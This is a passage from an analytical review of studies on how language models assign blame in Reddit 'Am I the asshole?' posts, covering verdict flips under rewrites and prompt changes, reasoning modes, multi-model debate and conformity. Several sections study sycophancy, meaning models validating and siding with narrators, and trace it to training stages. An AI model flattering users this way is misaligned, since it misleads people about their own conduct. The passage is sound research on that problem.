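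These rates are probably too high, because they don't fit the study's own totals. NTA made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. If 8.9% of those flipped and at least 29.8% of the others did, then, leaving aside the rare INFO verdicts, the overall flip rate must be at least

0.556 × 8.9% + 0.444 × 29.8% ≈ 18.2%

but the reported overall rate is 12.4%. The YTA figure doesn't fit either. The preprint puts YTA flips at about 9% for surface edits and steering sentences, which account for nine of the eleven rewrites, and at 42.3% for the two changes in point of view. The average of those is 15%, about half of 29.8%.

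The preprint gives a second overall flip rate for NAH, 30.2%, which fits the totals much better than 54.0%. If the ESH rate is too high by the same factor, which is a guess, the true figure would be about 28%, still more than twice the average for all verdicts.

Some of the instability also follows from how rare ESH is. Suppose a model answers NTA on 600 posts and ESH on 50. After a rewrite, 20 posts move from ESH to NTA and 20 move the other way. The flip rate is 40% for ESH and 3.3% for NTA, though the model still answers ESH 50 times. Someone who gets an ESH verdict should therefore have less confidence in it than someone who gets NTA, but a high flip rate doesn't mean that rewriting makes a model more one-sided overall.

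Flips also differ in whose fault they change. In 58% of them, the verdict on the narrator switched between at fault and not at fault. The other 42% were moves between YTA and ESH or between NTA and NAH, which changed only the judgement of the other party. These moves made up 72% of GPT-4.1's flips but only 22% of Qwen's, since Qwen seldom used ESH or NAH. A two-verdict study that groups ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA would count none of these flips, and would make GPT-4.1 look far more consistent than it is.

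### Telling the story in the third person

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that changing the point of view made verdicts that blame one party (YTA and NTA) less common and verdicts that blame both or neither (ESH and NAH) more common. Third-person narration had the strongest effect on verdicts. Changes in point of view flipped 30.2% of Qwen's verdicts, the most of any model tested, and 17.2% of GPT-4.1's, the fewest.

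The obvious explanation is that third-person narration creates distance from the narrator. A post that begins "I dated my ex for around 7 months" reads as one person's complaint. When the same post is about "the main person" and "their partner", the model may give the partner's side more weight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret the result similarly and conclude that models treat narrative voice as morally relevant.

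The first-person rewrite makes this less convincing. It kept the narrator's "I" and mainly removed references to Reddit and the forum's slang, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. If the two rewrites had the same effect apart from the change of voice, that change would account for only about six percentage points.

Both rewrites also changed the labels. The models chose from the forum's five verdicts for the original posts, but from labels such as "Main_At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault" for the third-person versions. Some of the extra shared-fault verdicts could come from the politer label, because a model might be less likely to call two people assholes than to say everyone was at fault.

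The labels on answer options can affect a model's answer even when they carry no meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied how sensitive models are to the wording of moral questions. The Royal Society's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that small changes, such as calling the options "Case 1" instead of "(A)", strongly influenced the answers. To isolate the effect of voice, a researcher would have to use the "at fault" labels on the original posts too.

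The rewriting itself is another possible cause. Two people checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, but one found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. A neutral retelling can easily make an act sound less deliberate, or drop the bitterness that made a narrator look bad.

A much smaller study, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), gives some support to the idea of distance. It compared 36 replies to first-person accounts of ambiguous social situations with 36 replies to comparable third-person accounts. The replies adopted the narrator's reading of events in 13 first-person cases (36%) and 7 third-person cases (19%), and reversed it in 3 first-person cases and 6 third-person cases. With so few replies, chance could easily produce differences this large, and the situations in the two groups were not identical.

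The same study found that 63 of the 72 replies used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still based their advice on a single interpretation. Cautious language is therefore poor evidence that a model has considered both sides. For example, a reply can say that the roommate "might" have had a reason for taking the food but give advice that assumes theft.

Someone who wants a less one-sided answer could still try describing a quarrel in the third person and asking who, if anyone, was at fault. This is easy to do, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that it makes ESH and NAH verdicts more likely. But the results don't show that the extra ESH verdicts were given to quarrels in which both people behaved badly, because the researchers compared each model's verdicts with its own earlier ones, not with the forum's.

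### Asking for the explanation first

In the main part of the study, each model had to give its verdict and then explain it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared this with three alternatives:

- The model writes its explanation first and then gives the verdict.
- The evaluation instructions move to the system prompt, a block of standing instructions separate from the user's message, while the post stays in the message.
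- The model gets only the post, with no instructions and no list of verdicts.

The sample consisted of 100 original posts and 100 texts for each of the eleven rewrites, 1,200 in total. It was deliberately balanced to include equal numbers of texts that GPT-4.1 itself had judged YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. Half of the texts therefore had ESH or NAH verdicts from GPT-4.1, compared with about 4% of official verdicts on the forum. The shares below can show the effect of a prompt, but they are not estimates of how often models take sides in ordinary use.

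| Prompt | One-sided verdicts | Verdicts that differ from verdict-first |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 71.0% | – |
| Explanation first | 67.2% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 78.8% | 22.5% |

All these percentages correspond to whole numbers of verdicts out of 400, so they almost certainly come from the four models' verdicts on the 100 original posts. If so, the numbers of one-sided verdicts are 284, 269 and 315.

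Asking for the explanation first removed a net 15 one-sided verdicts out of 284. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that deliberating before committing to a verdict makes models less likely to blame one party exclusively. That is plausible, since blaming only one person would fit poorly with an explanation that has just described what each did wrong. But 91 verdicts changed between the two prompts. If every change had been between a one-sided verdict and some other verdict, and each had been equally likely to go either way, a net difference of 15 or more would arise about one time in seven. The result looks stronger if fewer of the changes were of that kind, but weaker given that the four models judged the same posts. It is promising but needs to be tested on a larger sample.

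It is also unclear whether the explanation-first prompt produced more shared-fault verdicts. The preprint reports that ESH and NAH together rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, but this can't be right. With the explanation first, 67.2% of verdicts were one-sided and 0.2% of replies gave no verdict. That leaves 32.5% for ESH and NAH, which is 130 of the 400 verdicts, whereas 20.5% would be 82.

The figures of 15.2% and 20.5% may describe just one of the two labels. If that label is ESH, asking for the explanation first raised the number of shared-fault verdicts from 61 to 82. If it is NAH, ESH verdicts fell or stayed roughly level, from at most 55 to 48, and the models mainly gave more verdicts that blamed nobody. The second outcome would hardly be an improvement for conflicts in which both people were at fault, such as when someone throws out a roommate's things after the roommate stole food.

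Moving the instructions to the system prompt had a larger effect, adding a net 31 one-sided verdicts. Chance is unlikely to explain this increase, even if all 90 changed verdicts were relevant. But GPT-4.1 accounted for 39 of the 90 and Claude for only 11, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

The position of the instructions may not be the only thing that affected the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but the templates in their appendix differ. The system-prompt version shortens the definition of ESH to "Both parties are to blame" and leaves out the sentence saying that both people should be held responsible. It also requires the answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

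The choice of sample also affects the study's main conclusion, that changes to the prompt matter more than changes to the post. The rewrites flipped 12.4% of verdicts on the full set of posts, where most verdicts are stable NTAs, whereas the prompt changes flipped over 22% on a sample with many unstable verdicts. Across all four prompts, 79.6% of ESH verdicts changed at least once, compared with 40.5% of NTA verdicts. Reweighting these rates to match the full set's mix of verdicts lowers the overall share that changed at least once from about 67% to about 58%. Prompt changes probably still matter more than most rewrites, but by less than the unadjusted figures suggest. The third-person rewrite flipped 27.3% of verdicts on the full set, more than either of the prompts in the table flipped on the less stable sample.

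Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is presented. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas and gave one reason for acting and one against. Swapping the order of the reasons changed the model's judgement in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages changed it in 10% to 24%. Irrelevant remarks about the weather made no real difference, consistent with the small effects of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits.

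Those dilemmas asked whether the user should do something, so no answer could assign shared fault. Still, a narrator who starts an account of a quarrel with months of stolen food may get a different verdict from one who starts with the emptied shelf, even if both tell the whole story. When Tennant and colleagues had the user state a preferred answer, judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average, which is less than the effect of order.

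### When nobody asks for a verdict

The third prompt change, which gives the model only the post, had by far the largest effect. It is also the closest to ordinary use, since most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel don't give it five labels to choose from. YTA verdicts fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. Overall, 55% of the verdicts differed from those the same models gave when they had to choose a label first.

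The replies without a verdict can't account for the whole fall in YTA. YTA dropped from 153 to 37 out of 400, a loss of 116, but only 84 replies gave no verdict. Even if all 84 were on posts that had previously received YTA, at least 32 other YTA verdicts must have changed to a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the free replies as mostly supportive, with practical advice and soft judgements. This fits the leniency towards narrators that two-verdict studies have found.

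To compare free replies with labels, the researchers had another model sort the replies. Criticism of the narrator alone counted as YTA, and criticism of both parties counted as ESH. A reply that defended the narrator counted as NTA if it blamed the other party and NAH if it blamed nobody. A reply that only gave advice or a summary counted as INFO. On the forum, INFO means the commenter needs more facts, but a model's reply could get this label even if the model had all the facts and simply didn't judge anyone.

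The rule for ESH is hard to apply because most replies mention something each person could have done better. For example, a reply might say, "Your roommate shouldn't have taken your food, but throwing everything out was an overreaction." One reader would count two criticisms and label it ESH. Another would read the first half as sympathy and the second as the judgement, and label it YTA. The label given to a free reply therefore depends on who sorts it, whereas a model that has to give a label makes that choice itself.

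The two people who sorted replies by hand often disagreed on this point. They agreed on about two thirds of the replies, but with only 59 replies, the margin of error is about 12 points. (The preprint gives both 66.1% and 67.8%, a difference of one reply.) The sorting model agreed with them less often, matching one person on 47.5% of the replies and the other on 55.9%. The model's figures are for GPT-4.1 mini, but a note elsewhere in the preprint lists a Gemini model as the sorter, so they may not describe the system that produced the main results.

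If the actual sorter was about as accurate as the tested one, much of the 55% flip rate could be sorting error. Even if every free reply expressed the same judgement that the model had given as a label, a sorter that matched a human reader only half the time would make about half of the verdicts appear to have changed. The share of replies with no verdict is also doubtful, since the tested sorter put 40% of the hand-checked replies in that category and the two people put only 15% to 19% there.

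The sorter was much better at a simpler task, deciding whether a reply faulted the narrator at all. Its agreement with the human readers on this question (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that free replies are softer on narrators, but the evidence on how often they blame both people is poor because it depends on the distinction that the human readers found hardest.

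A prompt can also ask for a particular tone, which may affect the substance of the reply. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* reports that asking models to be more receptive to the user's point of view can also make them more deferential. The researchers avoided this by first anchoring each model to its own independent judgement, which made the replies much more receptive but no more deferential. They used posts that the forum had judged YTA, so it is unknown whether the method would preserve an ESH verdict.

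### Do base rates explain the drift towards NTA?

When a rewrite flipped a verdict, the new verdict was most often NTA. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to base rates. NTA is the most common verdict, so a changed verdict is likely to be NTA, and the pattern doesn't necessarily mean the models are biased towards narrators.

This explains where individual flips land, but it also makes a prediction that their data can test. Suppose a rewrite did nothing except make the model judge the post again. Many ESH verdicts would become NTA, but about as many NTA verdicts would become ESH, as in the example with 20 posts moving each way. Base rates alone should therefore produce no net movement. The preprint counts how many flips moved the narrator from at fault (YTA or ESH) to not at fault (NTA or NAH), and how many went the other way:

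| Change | Towards fault | Towards clearing the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 239 | 490 |
| Changes in point of view | 1,852 | 1,254 |
| Sentences against the narrator | 1,931 | 601 |
| Sentences for the narrator | 1,404 | 938 |
| All changes to the prompt | 395 | 1,715 |

(The surface row is what remains after subtracting the other three kinds of rewrite from the preprint's total.)

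In every row, changes in one direction clearly outnumber changes in the other. Across all the rewrites, 5,426 verdicts moved towards faulting the narrator and 3,283 towards clearing the narrator, so there was no overall drift towards clearing narrators that base rates could explain. Even the surface edits, which the paper describes as largely symmetric, cleared the narrator twice as often as they faulted the narrator.

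When changes to the prompt moved a verdict, moves that cleared the narrator outnumbered moves towards fault by 4.3 to 1. Free replies accounted for 775 of the moves that cleared the narrator and 100 of the moves towards fault. Without them the ratio is still about 3.2 to 1, so the supportive tone of free replies explains only part of this imbalance.

The choice of sample could explain some of the rest. The researchers picked many texts because GPT-4.1 had given them one of its rarer verdicts, and some of those verdicts were probably flukes. When GPT-4.1 judged the texts again, it would tend to return to its usual verdict, NTA. But this mainly affects GPT-4.1, which made only about a quarter of the prompt-related flips on the original posts. Base rates and selection together therefore seem too weak to produce a ratio of 4.3 to 1, and the prompt changes themselves probably made the models more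 lenient.

Verdicts can shift towards clearing narrators without becoming more one-sided. A change from ESH to NTA leaves one person blamed instead of two, and a change from YTA to NAH leaves nobody blamed instead of one. Both changes clear the narrator, so the ratio of 4.3 to 1 would be the same whichever was more common.

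## Do longer reasoning and debate between models produce more shared-fault verdicts?

No published result shows that longer reasoning makes models answer ESH ("everyone sucks here") more often, and debate can raise or lower the ESH share depending on which models take part. Both methods seem as if they should increase it, because a model that reasons before answering can consider both people's conduct, and two models that start from opposite verdicts might each identify a different person's fault.

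### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before it answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, all of which are now old. They reused the 1,200 texts from their prompt experiment and three of its prompts (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt). The models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva contrast this with the 12.4% flip rate for rewritten posts, but the comparison isn't fair because the 1,200 texts are a less stable sample.

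The preprint doesn't give the reasoning models' ESH share, but it does break down 168 of their flips. In 48 the model cleared a narrator it had blamed, in 38 it blamed a narrator it had cleared, and the other 82 didn't change whether the narrator was at fault. The difference between 48 and 38 is small enough to be chance. The 82 would include any moves between YTA and ESH, but the breakdown doesn't show which way those moves went.

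The fairest test compares a model with its own reasoning version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three prompts on 69.2% of texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so on 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3, the model it is based on. With about 1,100 texts each, both differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but these are different models, and the sample puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because it overrepresents that model's rarer verdicts.

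Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a model search the reasoning for re-checking, such as reconsidering a first impression or making the best case for the person about to be blamed. The three verdicts matched 37.9% of the time when re-checking appeared under all three prompts and 76.2% when it appeared under none. The obvious explanation is that hard quarrels cause both the re-checking and the disagreement. As evidence for this, the preprint reports that when one model re-checked its reasoning on a text, the others did so 85.2% of the time. That is well above the overall rate given in the main text, where re-checking occurs in 45.8% of all reasoning traces. But the appendix gives the overall rate as 85.6%, and if that is correct, 85.2% is about what chance would produce.

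In 58.3% of reasoning traces, the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before it had properly considered both people. Only 28.4% of traces contained a re-check that might have changed the verdict (50.0% for Claude, 14.0% for QwQ). One kind of re-check tests for consistency, such as noticing that if the husband is to blame for one thing, the wife must be to blame for another, which leads directly to a shared-fault verdict (ESH). This kind made up only 0.3% of QwQ's re-checks.

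### Newer reasoning models

Newer models can often run with reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares the two settings on 100 invented scenarios, from trolley problems to policy disputes. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so none could answer that both sides were at fault.

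The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Qwen3.5 wrote an average of 2,639 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, while Claude wrote 33, which is a sentence or two. Claude's 1% is therefore poor evidence about the effect of long reasoning.

On the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. But Madur chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so agreement would probably have risen on any second attempt. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed.

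In a less closely related test, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had models allocate healthcare between two patients, with the option of leaving the choice to chance. They took that option 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without. Two of the seven model families accounted for most of the difference. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, for example, chose "Patient A" 32.8% of the time without reasoning and 1.7% with it. Reasoning may make some models less willing to favour one person, but declining to choose between two patients is closer to NAH than to ESH.

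### Two ways to run a debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts that had divided the forum. None of the three is a reasoning model. In a simultaneous debate, two models each give a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. The debate ends if the verdicts match. Otherwise, each model reads the other's answer and both respond again, for up to four rounds. In a turn-by-turn debate, the second model reads the first one's answer before giving its own, even in the first round. The ending rule is the same. The researchers prompted the models to treat the correct verdict as the top priority and not to switch to a wrong one just to reach agreement.

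In the simultaneous debates, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed immediately on 66.1% of posts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on 53.0%. When the models disagreed, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so on 3.1% of all posts when debating Claude, which changed its own verdict on 28.2%, and on only six of 1,000 posts when debating Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when debating each other (34.1% and 33.3%).

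Gemini reportedly changed its verdict in 41.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, but that figure is probably about ten points too high. The two models reached agreement after the first round on only 29.0% of posts. To get to 41.2%, Gemini would also have had to change its verdict in about 122 of the 174 debates that ended without agreement, but another breakdown in the paper implies that it kept its first verdict in about 155 of them.

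### Which way the ESH verdicts moved

The final verdicts mostly matched those of whichever model was less likely to change its verdict. The table gives the percentage of ESH verdicts, with the models in the order named. The last column is approximate because it is based on the paper's description of the final shares.

| Pair | Judging alone | First round | Agreed verdicts after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
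| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 18.4 and 9.2 | 21.4 and 8.8 | Close to GPT-4.1's 8.8 |
| Claude and Gemini | 18.4 and 24.5 | 21.0 and 7.4 | Close to Claude's 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 9.2 and 24.5 | 5.4 and 6.3 | Close to GPT-4.1's 5.4 |

In its debates with GPT-4.1, Claude opened with ESH on 214 posts. GPT-4.1 opened with ESH on only 88, so the two initially disagreed on at least 126 of Claude's 214. Claude switched from ESH to NTA on about 90 posts and kept ESH to the end on about 36. GPT-4.1 switched from NTA to ESH on about four. Debating GPT-4.1 therefore made Claude's verdicts more one-sided, in the narrator's favour.

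In debates with Gemini, Claude changed its verdict from NTA to ESH on roughly 60 posts and from ESH to NTA on roughly 35. Gemini changed from YTA to ESH on roughly 95. This is the only pairing in which debate clearly produced more shared-fault verdicts than the two models averaged in the first round.

Some of those verdicts may be compromises. If one model blames the narrator and the other blames the roommate, both can agree on ESH without withdrawing their original accusations. The agreement could reflect real faults that each model had missed, or it could be the easiest way to end the disagreement.

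One turn-by-turn debate among all three models shows how this can happen. The narrator didn't want to spend the money he had saved for moving house on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, and his girlfriend called the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini opened with NTA, which blamed only the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT-4.1 both answered NAH, which blamed nobody. In the third round Gemini switched to ESH, blaming both, on the ground that the narrator could have tried harder to find a compromise. One round later it switched to NAH and the debate ended in agreement. Gemini changed its verdict twice although the facts stayed the same, and if the other two models had accepted its third-round verdict, the result would have counted as a consensus on shared fault.

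### What the debate prompt did to Gemini

Gemini's verdicts changed more when it was told it was in a debate than most models' verdicts change during one. Judging alone, it answered ESH on 24.5% of posts and gave one-sided verdicts on 65.7%. In the first round of a debate, before it had read anything from the other model, it answered ESH on 7.4% of posts against Claude and 6.3% against GPT-4.1, and its one-sided share was 85.0% and 86.1%, respectively. Most of the shift was toward NTA, which rose from 26.6% to just over half. Gemini's first-round verdicts matched those it gave alone on only about 54% of posts, compared with roughly 86% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Claude.

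Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that Gemini is more sensitive to the debate prompt and framing. The framing may not be the whole cause, because the debate prompt differs from the solo prompt in other ways. It uses the same shortened definition of ESH as the system-prompt version in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, and it asks for up to two paragraphs of ordinary text instead of one paragraph in a structured format. A test that changed only the mention of another model would isolate the effect of the framing.

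Because of the drop, the measured effect of debate also depends on the baseline. Gemini's ESH share nearly tripled from the first round of its debate with Claude, from 7.4% to about 21%, but it ended slightly below the share in Gemini's solo verdicts. A study that reported only the verdicts before and after the exchange would attribute to debate shared-fault verdicts that Gemini was already giving on its own.

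### Inertia and conformity

Speaking order had a large effect in the turn-by-turn debates. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did, fewer than the 66.1% when neither model could see the other's answer. So GPT-4.1, which rarely changed its own verdict, readily adopted Claude's when Claude went first. Claude, if anything, agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's verdict. In three-way debates, more than 70% of posts ended as NTA when GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, but not when Claude went second.

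Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarise these patterns with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score. The score starts with how much the language model generally favours that verdict and how well the verdict suits the post. It then changes if the language model gave the same verdict in the previous round (inertia), and for each time another model has given it (conformity). The results are odds ratios, which are the factors by which the odds of a verdict are multiplied:

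| Model | Gave the same verdict last round | Another model gave it in an earlier round | Another model gave it earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 has a 20% chance of answering ESH to a post, or odds of 0.25. If another model has just answered ESH in the same round, the odds become 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.3, or a 70% chance. For Claude, the chance would rise only from 20% to 20.5%.

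The exact figures depend on the statistical model. Allowing for differences between individual debates lowers GPT-4.1's 9.20 to about 6, though the ranking of the three stays the same. Each factor also applies equally to all verdicts, so the table can't show whether models give up ESH more easily than NTA. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, had an odds ratio of about 0.5 for verdicts given earlier in the same round, so it tended to disagree with the model that went first.

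Reasoning models might conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested whether twelve models would adopt a unanimous majority's answer. They did so 13.3% of the time when answering directly and 6.7% when told to reason step by step. However, those tasks had correct answers, which a model can check for itself in a way that it can't check a verdict on a quarrel.

### Questions on which people are divided

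In another form of debate, models argue for assigned positions and a judge picks the winner. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) used this form to test whether models stay neutral on questions that divide people. Its ten sets of questions include 100 posts that split the forum's readers evenly, taken from the corpus of Lourie and colleagues.

A model first answered each question directly, and could take a side or call the matter debatable. Next, it compared a short argument for each side and could declare a tie. Finally, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds while a third copy judged, again with the option of a tie. The appendix to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* gives the percentage of neutral answers on the 100 forum posts:

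| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.0 | 26.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 10.7 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 0.7 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 26.7 | 25.5 |

Four of the five models became much less neutral when they judged a debate, while the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, became more neutral. Part of the drop comes from a change in the question, because a model can judge a quarrel debatable and still rate one side's argument as better written.

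A neutral answer also differs from a shared-fault verdict. A tie means the arguments are equally good, and an even split among readers may only mean that they disagree about the narrator. Radharapu and colleagues accept that neutrality isn't always the right answer to a question that divides people. Still, the results suggest that a model that presents both sides of a quarrel when asked directly may pick a winner when asked to judge a contest.

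The rate of ties depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Across all ten sets of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model was arguing. If the arguments had decided the outcome, those rates should have varied more with the debaters.

### Is agreement evidence of a good verdict?

The best argument for trusting agreement reached in debate is that the models' reasons converge along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values, such as honest communication or personal autonomy, in each debater's explanation, then measured the overlap between the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.43 when Claude and Gemini first disagreed but later agreed, and only from 0.27 to 0.31 when they never agreed.

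The convergence in values could come from persuasion, but the required format puts the verdict before the explanation. A model that switches to its opponent's verdict must then justify it, and it can reuse the opponent's reasons. Doing so would make the values converge even if the model had switched only to end the disagreement.

The instructions also affect how often models agree. GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree on 17.4% of posts under the standard prompt, 7.3% when the prompt made agreement as important as correctness, and 23.9% when it told each model to concentrate on convincing the other. The posts were the same in all three cases, so the extra agreements can't reflect better evidence about who was at fault.

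Agreement reached this way is therefore weak evidence that a verdict divides the blame well. Agreement in the first round of a simultaneous debate is more informative, because neither model has seen the other's answer. But two models that both favour NTA will often agree by chance. Based on their first-round verdict shares, Claude and GPT-4.1 would match on about 47% of posts if their verdicts were unrelated, compared with the 66.1% observed. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the figures are 45% and 53.6%. Someone who wants a second opinion on a quarrel would do better to ask two models separately and look at where their answers differ than to have them debate until one changes its verdict.

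## Why might a model settle on one party?

At least five explanations are plausible, and no published study seems to have tested any of them on posts that the community voted ESH ("everyone sucks here"). A model may:

- copy the forum's usual verdicts;
- favour the user, because training rewarded replies that people liked;
- squeeze a mixed judgement into a single label;
- believe a story that the narrator has slanted;
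- cast one person as the wrongdoer and the other as the victim.

Tests on other posts count against the simplest versions of the base-rate and approval explanations, but they don't single out a winner.

### What each explanation predicts for ESH posts

| Explanation | Where the errors should go | What should reduce them | If the other party tells the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Mostly NTA | Removing signs that the text comes from the forum | NTA again |
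| User approval | Mostly NTA | Telling the story in the third person | NTA again |
| Single label | To whichever verdict clears the less guilty person | Free text | The same person gets the blame |
| Slanted story | Mostly NTA | A neutral account with the missing facts | NTA again |
| Wrongdoer and victim | NTA or YTA, depending on who looks like the victim | Showing that each person harmed the other | The same person gets the blame, if the facts stay the same |

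The last column covers the case where both people post about the quarrel. For example, the roommate who stole the food might write his own version, in which he comes home to find his shelf empty. A model that answers NTA to both posts sides with whoever tells the story, blaming the roommate the first time and the original narrator the second. If it answers NTA to one and YTA to the other, it blames the same person both times.

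Commenters chose from the same labels, read the same slanted story and presumably cast people as victims too, yet they voted ESH. These three factors can explain why a model departs from the community only if they affect the model more than they affect human readers. The other two explanations don't have this problem, because commenters aren't trying to predict the winning verdict and weren't trained to please the narrator.

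### Copying the usual verdict

A model that has read a lot of the forum could learn that narrators are usually in the right. By Bayes' rule, its odds of ESH against NTA after reading a post should be

P(ESH | post) / P(NTA | post) = [P(post | ESH) / P(post | NTA)] × [P(ESH) / P(NTA)]

With the official verdict shares from 2022–23, the last factor is 2.1/76.4, or about 1/36. ESH is therefore more likely than NTA only if the post is more than 36 times as typical of ESH as of NTA, while the threshold against YTA is only about 8 times. So if a post is 20 times as typical of ESH as of either one-sided verdict, a model that picks the most likely label will answer NTA.

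Real errors should be less lopsided than this suggests, because the narrator of an ESH post has usually done something wrong, so the post resembles a YTA post more than a typical NTA post does.

A model that always picked the most likely verdict would normally answer ESH less often than the community, but six of the seven older models answered it more often. The models' verdicts also don't all shift in the same direction. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had posts rewritten, GPT-4.1's verdicts shifted from NAH towards NTA, while DeepSeek's shifted towards ESH. If both models were drawn to the forum's most common verdict, both should have shifted towards NTA.

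A model could still be following the forum's habits, but only when it recognises the forum. A rewrite that removed the forum's slang changed many verdicts, but it also changed the labels, so the slang may not have been the cause.

### Training on what people like

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then imitates example replies (instruction tuning), and then learns from comparisons in which a person or another model picks one of two replies (preference training). Many researchers blame the last stage for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

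*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. This is evidence that training rewards a gentle tone, but not that it rewards NTA verdicts, since a reply can validate someone's feelings and still tell them they were wrong.

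In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies on a mix of tests, one of which measured emotional validation on 2,000 YTA posts.

| Model | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
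| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Instruction tuning raised the score by 27 to 35 points. Preference training then raised it by 4 points in one model and slightly lowered it in the other two. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from instruction tuning.

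The jump from the first column to the second is probably less exact than it looks, because the pretrained models received a different kind of prompt and only their coherent replies counted. The comparison between the last two columns, which is the one that matters for preference training, doesn't have that problem. Human approval could still have influenced the models earlier, because developers often use replies from existing chatbots as examples for instruction tuning, and those chatbots may have learned their tone from human preferences. The results are therefore evidence against preference training as the main direct cause, at least in small models, but they don't rule out human approval as the original source.

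Training could also favour narrators by accident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 free replies by eight models to posts where the forum blamed the narrator. Replies that endorsed the narrator were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controls for the model and the post. Penalising long replies might therefore encourage endorsement. However, when they trained a small model with such a penalty, they found no significant change in how often it flipped its answers in a sycophancy test. They also found no reliable link between reply length and the verdicts the models gave when asked for only YTA or NTA.

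If approval is the cause, a model should be harsher on a narrator who isn't its user. Earlier models often were, but the newest ones treated users and strangers about equally on YTA posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted confident words such as "clearly" and subtracted cautious ones such as "perhaps". Retelling posts in the third person raised the difference by 0.082 words per 100, which fits the idea that models soften their judgements for users. But that is only about one word in 1,200, and a first-person rewrite produced more than half that increase.

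### What a bias towards "no" would do to "Am I the asshole?"

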